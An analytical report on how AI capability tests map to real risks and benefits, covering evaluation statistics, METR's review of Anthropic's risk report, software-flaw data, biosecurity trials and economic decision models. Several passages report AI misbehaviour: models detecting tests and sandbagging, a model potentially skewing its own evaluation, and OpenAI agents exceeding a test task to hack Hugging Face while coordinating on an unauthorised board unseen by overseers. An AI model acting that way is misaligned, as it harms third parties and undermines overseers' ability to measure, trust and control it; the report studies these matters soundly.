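If 100 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, a test that detects 80% of dangerous models would find 80 and miss 20. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 900, it would flag 90 and clear 810. A model with a negative result would then have a 2.4% chance of being dangerous (20 of 830), and one with a positive result would have a 47% chance (80 of 170). If poor elicitation cut the detection rate to 40%, the test would miss 60 dangerous models, and the risk after a negative result would rise to 6.9% (60 of 870).

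| Prior | Sensitivity | Chance of the ability after a negative result | Chance after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 10% | 40% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 30% | 80% | 8.7% | 77% |
| 30% | 40% | 22% | 63% |

A jump in capability can both raise the prior, because the model is more likely to have the dangerous ability, and lower the sensitivity, because testers have had less practice at getting the best out of the model. The risk that remains after a negative result is about nine times as high in the last row as in the first.

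More tests help if they have different weaknesses. If two independent tests each have 80% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate, negative results on both would cut a 10% prior probability that a model has a dangerous ability to about 0.5%. But if both tests use the same inadequate prompts, the second adds very little information. Nobody knows the prior or the sensitivity precisely, so a developer should check whether its decision would change under less favourable assumptions.

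### How testers miss an ability

Developers put considerable effort into elicitation. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested versions from several points in training, including "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It based its assessment on the highest score any version achieved. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists tools, agent software and extended thinking among the other methods companies report.

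Testers can miss a large part of a model's ability if they try only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. In one automated test for AI research, an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance compared with Anthropic's standard one.

Human participants can also fail to use a model well. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. A trial with inexperienced users may therefore underestimate how much the model would help people who have learned to use it well.

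A negative result also becomes less reliable with time, because people keep improving the tools around a model after its release. Testers can allow for this with a safety margin. If they expect better tools to double the score, they should stop ruling out the ability once the model reaches half the score that would worry them.

Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could use such work to influence how its own abilities are measured, but it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. A more ordinary risk is that hurried staff accept code they don't fully understand and then mistake a broken test for an incapable model.

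Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 leading models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. All of them scored well above chance, though far from perfectly, and newer models were generally better than older ones from the same company. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in real use.

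The study doesn't show how often models do either. The researchers asked the models directly, so if the models answered honestly, the results probably overstate how often they notice a test without prompting. Still, developers can no longer assume that a model did its best on a test, and Li and colleagues argue that a safety case based on an easily recognisable test has to account for the possibility that the model would behave differently in real use.

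### Saturated and leaked tests

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index as warning that evaluations meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months", meaning the best models get nearly everything right. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved almost every problem in the security benchmark Cybench when it had 30 attempts at each, and succeeded 66% of the time on the first attempt in CyberGym, another security test. Anthropic considered all its cybersecurity tests saturated and said it could no longer use them to track progress. Its staff had also seen the model do things that the tests did not capture.

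In the Bayesian example, saturation means a very high rate of false alarms. If every dangerous model and 90% of harmless ones pass a test, a pass raises the probability of danger only from 10% to 11%. Failing the test would still show that a model is harmless, but hardly any new models fail. Testers then need harder tasks. Irregular, a testing laboratory that works with developers and governments, released a new set of hacking tasks in late June.

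Leaked questions also inflate scores. When answers appear online, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then remember an answer it couldn't work out. Developers try to filter such material out, but Anthropic says this is "not an exact science". A few of the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues also found questions from two of the benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those benchmarks.

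Leaks usually make a model look more dangerous than it is, so they are less likely than weak elicitation to cause a careless release. But they make it harder to tell whether a higher score reflects a real gain. Testing with unpublished material avoids this problem. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which the model predicts whether experiments will support particular hypotheses. OpenAI used 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. So few results give an imprecise score. A model that predicted 15 of the 21 correctly would score 71%, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 86%.

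### METR's review of Anthropic's February report

Because its tests were saturated, Anthropic relied on its staff's judgment for an important safety claim. Its policy has a threshold for models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic could easily rule this out for a model with low benchmark scores, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cutoff, so it mainly used its staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low.

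METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, agrees that the risk was very low but explains why METR considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it.

The most important question in the survey of 16 employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" could not have shown that the risk was very low.

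The result was not unanimous at first. Five employees gave other responses, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but following up only on the answers that implied more risk can shift the result toward lower risk.

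The wording could have had a similar effect. Staff read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to help rule the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted, based on its trials with software developers, that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

METR also wanted evidence for Anthropic's assumption that AI research is an early indicator for other fields, though it thought the assumption was probably right. A model doesn't have to replace researchers completely to be dangerous. If AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

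METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording that recorded how long each person had used the model and let people either choose "below 1%" or enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to report measures that might reveal an acceleration early, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research. For the broader claim, METR suggested comparing AI with human experts in different fields or running uplift trials.

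METR was willing to accept the conclusion because of other evidence. Its own tests had found limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated a field of research. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use before release. The survey could have given an equally reassuring result for a more dangerous model, so the correct conclusion doesn't show that the survey was reliable.

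Anthropic did share enough for an outsider to find these faults, and it removed nothing from the review, although it could have vetoed publication. Other companies have disclosed less. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* points out that Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but did not publish the results.

### When tests can't rule an ability out

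A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability can act as if the model has it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In the example with 1,000 models, the same policy would put safeguards on all 170 models with a positive result, including 90 that don't need them. That can be worthwhile if the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they could prevent.

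The developer then has to show that its safeguards work, or that the model would not misuse its abilities. Anthropic has committed to publishing a report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, partly to avoid relying on difficult judgements about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Tests of safeguards also have statistical limits. If a red team tries 300 times to get around a filter and never succeeds, the filter could still fail 1% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly get through, so developers also need ways to notice and stop repeated attempts.

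As automated tests become less useful, developers depend more on experts and human trials, which take longer. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, when Anthropic was already releasing Opus 4.6.

Evaluators also have to decide whose abilities they are measuring. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model, since each starts with different skills and equipment. A model that can't guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure might still save a trained team months of work. CSIS also recommends new tests whenever a model's performance changes materially.

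The Opus 4.6 assessment shows how hard this can be. In a trial with experts, the model was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made critical errors that would have caused the experts' procedures to fail. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but said the case was less clear than it would like, partly because it has limited access to information about who might attempt such an attack and what help they would need. Governments are better placed to supply that information than developers are to discover it by testing models.

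## How a capability gain becomes harm or benefit

A test can show that a model can find software flaws or explain a laboratory method. Whether that ability leads to harm or benefit depends on who gets the model, what they use it for and what obstacles they face. The table traces one ability to both outcomes.

| Link | Someone fixes a flaw | Someone exploits a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model can find flaws in software | The model can find flaws in software |
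| Access | The software's maintainers or a security firm have the model | A criminal has the model, or one as good |
| Use | They scan the software and check the results | The criminal builds an attack and picks a target |
| Obstacles or defences | Maintainers are short of time and users are slow to install the fix | Filters block the request, or the target has already installed the fix |
| Outcome | An attack never happens | Theft, extortion or an outage |

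### Marginal risk and marginal benefit

Marginal risk is the harm that a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, such as search engines, textbooks and older models. Marginal benefit is the good it adds beyond those same tools. For many kinds of misuse, a simple product gives the expected harm:

expected harm = people with access × share who try × chance of success × harm per success

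The marginal risk is this figure with the new model minus the same figure without it.

Suppose 1,000 people have access to AI, 2% of them attempt a certain fraud, and 10% of attempts succeed. That makes 20 attempts and 2 successes. A new model scores twice as high on a relevant benchmark, but banks still stop most of the payments, so the success rate rises only to 12%. There are now 2.4 successes on average, an increase of 0.4. If the new model also makes the fraud easy enough that twice as many people try it, there are 4.8 successes, an increase of 2.8. The added harm is seven times as large in the second case, although the benchmark score is the same.

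Doubling a score can also more than double an outcome, or leave it unchanged. In the ten-step task from earlier, a modest gain in accuracy per step raised the rate of finished tasks more than fivefold. But if maintainers can repair only 100 flaws a month, a model that finds 200 a month instead of 100 makes their queue longer without increasing repairs.

The estimated harm or benefit of a new model depends on what it is compared with. A developer that compares each model only with the one before can miss a large change. If five models in a row each raise the success rate of an attack by a fifth, no single release looks alarming, but the last model gives attackers about 2.5 times the original rate (1.2^5). Similarly, if two companies release equally capable models in the same week, each can correctly say that its release added almost nothing. Counting the rival's model as already available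 is fair when one company is deciding about its own release, but a government considering a rule for all developers should compare the world with both models to the world with neither.

### Software flaws: more found, more exploited, few fixed

Cybersecurity has the best data on both harm and benefit. Researchers list known software flaws in a public register called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, compared with about 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. *Google* (Greig, 2026) reports that the monthly total rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

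Attackers exploit about 1.4% of these flaws, and that share has stayed steady. If that share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. In 2025, 1.4% would have been about 670 flaws, and by mid-November 2026 it was about 1,400.

Other counts disagree about the size of the increase. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Talos, Cisco's threat research unit. Published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. On those figures, the exploited share fell by a third (1.37 / 2.05 = 0.67). Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google's researchers found exploitation had grown by almost 100%. The lists also differ greatly in length. VulnCheck recorded nearly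 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, while Google recorded 141 in the first eight months.

Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks published and exploited security flaws, deliberately does not calculate the share of published flaws that are exploited. Some of the growth in published flaws is due to more organisations being able to issue CVE numbers. The number of exploited flaws is therefore a better guide to harm than the share, though still a rough one, because a single flaw can have one victim or thousands.

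Attackers have also become faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). But the proportion of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, so attackers were exploiting known flaws sooner rather than getting to unknown ones first more often. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a fix, which reveals the flaw. If so, a fix protects the people who install it but also helps attackers target those who haven't.

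There is little sign that flaws found by AI are especially useful to criminals. By July, attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck could attribute to AI discovery, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general.

The benefit depends on repairing flaws, and repairs have lagged far behind the models' ability to find them. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, the best models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic and selected partners have used Claude Mythos Preview since April to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives the following counts for open-source software on 2 November.

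| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

A lower number of fixes has had more publicity. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had received (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, the numbers differ because the ledger's "fixed" label covers only some of the repairs, while the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic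 sells the model, so each has a reason to prefer its own number. Even 629 is only about 12% of the flaws reported.

The gap between findings and fixes has been widening. From early September to early November, the number of findings rose by 45% and the number marked as fixed rose by 7%, based on figures in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Some of the gap is due to the long time it takes to write patches. Anthropic says the main constraint is the human work of checking what the models find.

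To get around that constraint, Anthropic now sends unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them, which moves the work to people who are often volunteers. Anthropic sent 45 reports to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used data-transfer program. Of the 34 reports public by early November, the curl project had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and still had nine to assess, according to VulnCheck. Anthropic's published accuracy of 94.2% applies only to the findings that outside firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search in which every finding is checked before it is reported, and says that maintainers have fixed the problems in 80% of its 120 reports. The comparison is informal, but it fits the view that the capacity for careful checking now limits the benefit more than the models do.

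Some findings also have no marginal benefit. The ledger marks 1,654 as duplicates, and Garrity warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first.

The ledger leaves out what may be the largest benefit, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own software without reporting to it. Before June, Microsoft's monthly security release covered about 100 flaws. In October it covered 1,415, of which attackers were known to have exploited one. Talos expects the number of newly found flaws to fall once AI has worked through the old code. If it does, and if programmers don't add new flaws as quickly as AI finds the old ones, much of the present burden on maintainers will be temporary, but the repairs will last.

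### Biology: help with some links in the chain

The evidence on biological misuse comes from experiments, because researchers can't wait for real attacks. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

The finer measurements were more favourable to AI. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. Their statistical model estimated that the AI group was 1.32 times as likely as the internet group to complete the core tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 10 of 1,000 attempts would succeed without AI, the central estimate with AI is 13, with an interval from 7 to 24. The marginal risk from AI could then be anywhere from 3 fewer successes to 14 more.

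The benefit to novices was much clearer in tasks done on a computer. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised the accuracy of novices' answers from about 5% to over 17%, though it made no measurable difference on one long-form test. But answering questions correctly is only an early step toward completing an experiment. The models' poor advice was part of the problem even in the laboratory, where Rodriguez and colleagues found that many participants began the practical work with a plan that could not have succeeded. More accurate models may therefore remove one obstacle but leave people struggling with the next.

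People were also poor judges of how much AI helped. Over the eight weeks, those who had AI came to think it was less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial covers only part of the chain. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so they didn't have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention. The models also lacked the filters that would make public versions less helpful with dangerous questions. Both differences made the task easier than it would be in real life, yet the group with AI did no better overall. But the participants were novices working alone with models from 2025. A trained group with a current model might gain more, and no public laboratory trial has measured that.

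Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet, which is the right baseline for measuring AI's total effect. But a developer about to release a new model needs to know how much it adds to the models already available, and neither trial was designed to measure that.

### Loss of control: the Hugging Face incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

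In this attack, the agents supplied the "use" link themselves. Nobody asked for the attack, whereas with fraud or biological weapons a person wants to do harm and the model helps. This weakens the defences developers normally rely on, because screening customers and filtering their requests does little good when the request is legitimate and the agents go beyond it. Almost all the risk is also marginal, meaning that the agents add it to what existing tools already make possible, because a search engine or a textbook can't break into a company on its own.

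The incident is good evidence that agents of this generation can combine the skill for a real attack with a tendency to exceed their task, and that they can do so in large numbers. It is also evidence about supervision, because Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so one company's carelessness probably doesn't explain the pattern.

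The incident is weak evidence about how often such things happen, because the rate can't be calculated without the number of tests. One serious incident in 100 comparable tests would suggest a rate of about 1%, while one in 100,000 would suggest 0.001%. The incident also doesn't show that the agents were hostile to people or wanted power for its own sake. They were trying to do well on a test. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

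Amodei argues that the small damage is not reassuring, and worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with similar tendencies could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast assumes that abilities keep growing at the recent pace and that developers don't correct the tendencies in the meantime. There is good evidence for fast growth in ability. The second assumption is harder to judge, because the incident has given developers a strong reason to look for such behaviour and train it away. Defenders will also have better models by then.

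The three outside investigators spent only six days in total at OpenAI, and their report covers events only up to 13 July. They state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, apart from a few exceptions they mark. One of them, in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat. If that is right, developers also have to change what the agents try to do.

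### Promised and measured benefits

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. The benefits people have measured so far are much narrower, and most are in fields where someone can quickly check whether the AI was right.

Hurricane forecasting shows how a capability gain can become a benefit. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). This gives people about one extra day of warning. Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that up to 6 September the model had predicted the paths of the season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days.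 Forecasters could adopt the model quickly because they already issued daily forecasts and could compare them with what each storm did. But this is a specialised weather model, so a jump in general-purpose AI would not automatically bring a similar gain.

In mathematics, general-purpose models have produced results directly. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of algebraic calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check, as Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Few steps separate capability from outcome here, because the proof is itself the outcome and computers can do the checking, which would otherwise be the main obstacle. The proof's practical value may take decades to appear, if it ever does.

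Software rewrites also suit AI, because engineers can test the new program against the old one. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, with an AI bill of about $120,000, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* by Engineer's Codex (2026). The engineer who did most of the work estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two, which would make the project three to seven times as fast. Both are success stories from people who chose suitable projects, and neither has a comparison group. The labour saved is a marginal benefit only if the company would otherwise have paid for the rewrite.

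AI's effect on the whole economy is still hard to see. A quarter of US businesses use AI, and over 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same as before. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but that increase comes from spending on AI and would happen even if the models were useless.

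None of these figures measures the full benefit. If every firm in an industry saves money with AI and competition forces them to cut prices, their customers gain and profits stay flat. A person who gets good advice from a free chatbot adds little or nothing to GDP. Still, if AI were already transforming the economy, its effects should be clearer in these figures. The capability scores in earlier sections rose at a record pace over the same period, so they are a poor guide to the current economic benefit.

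Medicine, where the promises are greatest, has one of the longest chains of steps between a capability gain and its benefits. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) traces the difference to the time and money needed to check an idea. In mathematics, a program can generate and check huge numbers of candidates at almost no cost, while each biomedical test is slow and expensive and may settle only part of the question.

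Suppose a new treatment takes ten years, with two years for ideas and design and eight for experiments and trials. AI that did the ideas and design instantly would save two years. It could do more by choosing better candidates. If one in five passed the trials instead of one in ten, researchers would need to test only half as many for each successful treatment. So AI could improve medicine a great deal without making individual trials faster, but the evidence would take years to gather.

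### Why harms and benefits are hard to weigh against each other

Most benefits grow with the number of people who use a model well. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but a firm often has to retrain staff and reorganise work before it gains much. Some harms need only one capable group. This difference matters when a developer decides how widely to offer a model. For example, one user in 100,000 might want to cause serious harm, while all the others benefit equally.

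| Users | Total benefit | Chance of at least one malicious user | Average number of malicious users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% | 10 |

For fraud, the last column matters most, because ten criminals do about ten times as much damage as one. Wider access then increases benefit and harm in proportion. For a catastrophic attack that one person could carry out, the chance of at least one malicious user matters more. As access widens, that chance rises steeply at first and then levels off, while the benefit keeps growing. The example assumes that early users are a random sample of the public. A company that picks them carefully can get better results than the table shows.

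Delaying a model can also harm people, though they are harder to identify. Amodei's father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. If a new model would bring such cures forward, holding it back would harm the people who die in the meantime. How much harm it does depends on how much later the cure arrives. If clinical trials are the bottleneck and wouldn't start sooner anyway, a model that arrives three months late may delay the cure by much less than three months.

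A capability gain often benefits some people and harms others, which a net total of benefits and harms doesn't show. Anthropic gets a better product and a reputation for improving security from Project Glasswing, while Stenberg and other maintainers spend their time on reports that turn out to be wrong. OpenAI ran the test in July, and Hugging Face, which had no part in it, suffered the attack. Bengio and colleagues note that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A flaw in common software or a new disease would affect those regions anyway.

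Defenders can use the same abilities as attackers, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first. The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws they find. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, maintainers fix 100 a month, and criminals get an equally good model after four months. The criminals would then find 600 flaws still open. An eight-month head start would leave only 200, as would fixing 200 a month for four months. But if new code adds 100 serious flaws a month, maintainers who fix 100 a month make no progress, however long the head start.

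## Deciding when the evidence is incomplete

A developer usually has to decide what to do with a new AI system before anyone knows how likely it is to cause serious harm. Better evidence may arrive later, but waiting for it also has drawbacks. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this choice for advanced AI. The models' conclusions range from launching at once to never launching, mostly because they differ in a few assumptions that a reader can check.

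### Expected value, precaution and the value of waiting

To find the expected value of a choice, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a company can offer a new model for two periods. There is an 80% chance that the model is safe and brings benefits worth 10 per period, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous and does net harm worth 30 per period. The expected value of offering it is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 for one period and 4 for both. By this rule, the company should release the model.

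Under a precautionary rule, a one-in-five chance of serious harm would be reason enough to hold the model back, whatever the benefits. The rule doesn't need precise probabilities, which is an advantage when nobody has them. A 2023 open letter, which Gans (2024) quotes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and for safety protocols that would make such models "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But precaution gives no clear answer when both choices could do irreversible harm, for example when holding back a model would delay the cure for a fatal disease and so lead to more deaths.

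Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher accounted for the value of waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to build on a wild area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in the future. Because development can't be undone, waiting has a value of its own, which economists call option value: it keeps the choice open. In the example, a company that waits one period learns whether its model is safe and releases it only if it is. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, twice as much as releasing at once.

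| Situation | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything new | 4 | 2 |
| The company learns the truth after one period but can't withdraw the model | 4 | 8 |
| The company learns the truth after one period and can withdraw the model | 10 | 8 |

In the last case, releasing now is worth 2 in the first period and 8 in the second, when the company keeps offering the model only if it is safe. Waiting is best only if information will arrive and the release is hard to undo. A company can withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't recall one whose weights it has published.

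### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) present an economic model of a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. They assume that each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come, however few of them use the technology. If a disaster does strike, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one. For example, schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they harm students' education.

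A sector should adopt the technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from getting trapped with it. Suppose a sector produces 100 a year with the old technology and 120 with the new one, and a disaster would cause damage of 240 a year. The discount rate is 5%, and output grows by 2% a year with the old technology and 3% with the new. A trapped sector loses old output worth 100 / (0.05 − 0.02), or about 3,300, and suffers net damage worth (240 − 120) / (0.05 − 0.03), or 6,000. The gain is 20 a year, so adoption is worthwhile if the yearly chance of getting trapped in a disaster is below 20 / 9,300, or about 0.21%.

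If the new technology grows by 4% a year instead, the net damage doubles to 12,000 and the limit falls to 0.13%. So when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should start in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and speed up only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly, because they don't bear all the damage.

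Gans replies that people may discover some harms only through use. In the two-period example, waiting would then teach the company nothing and be worth only 2. If the company can withdraw the model, it should release it to everyone, which is worth 10. If it can't, a partial release may be best. For example, if the chance of discovering a danger in the first period equals the share of users who have the model, releasing it to two-thirds of users is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for releasing it to everyone and 2 for waiting.

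Each assumption fits some harms. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so discovering the danger did not require a public release. But it would have been hard to measure the burden of AI-written bug reports on volunteer maintainers before the reports began to arrive. Neither theory allows for evidence that goes out of date, although experience with one model may be a poor guide to a much stronger successor.

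### Economic growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford University economist Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In the simplest version, which uses illustrative figures, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of use brings a 1% chance that everyone dies.

How long people should keep using the AI depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. They should stop when this ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the extinction risk, which here is 10% / 1% = 10. By standard estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio today is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

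How fast the ratio rises depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With log utility, a person's wellbeing is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1. With the stronger curvature that economists write as γ = 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*.

| Consumption (today = 1) | Wellbeing with log utility | Wellbeing with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
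| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7.0 |

With log utility, the ratio reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, by which time the total chance of extinction is 33%. With γ = 2, the ratio equals 7*c* − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. Society should then stop using the AI after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the extinction risk is 2% a year instead, the target ratio is 5. Today's ratio is already above 5 with either curvature, so society shouldn't use the AI at all.

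Jones also considers AI that brings a single risk of extinction at the start. The table gives the largest such risk worth taking.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

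With γ = 2, even infinite wealth raises wellbeing only from 6 to 7. That gain would justify an extinction risk of up to one in seven, or 14%, but ordinary growth would provide part of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. With log utility, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and much of the economic literature assumes that the value of extra wealth falls faster than log utility implies.

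Longer lives matter far more than wealth once curvature is strong, because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption, but an extra decade of life is still valuable to them. If AI also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. A government that accepts this argument for taking risks therefore needs good evidence that AI will extend lives, and so far there is little.

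Jones compares using the AI with never using it, but acknowledges that waiting until safety work has lowered the risk may be better. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to pauses. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause is the best choice in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that should accept less risk than the table allows.

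### How much to spend on safety

Society can pay to make AI safer even if development goes ahead. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from US agencies' valuation of about $10 million for preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%.

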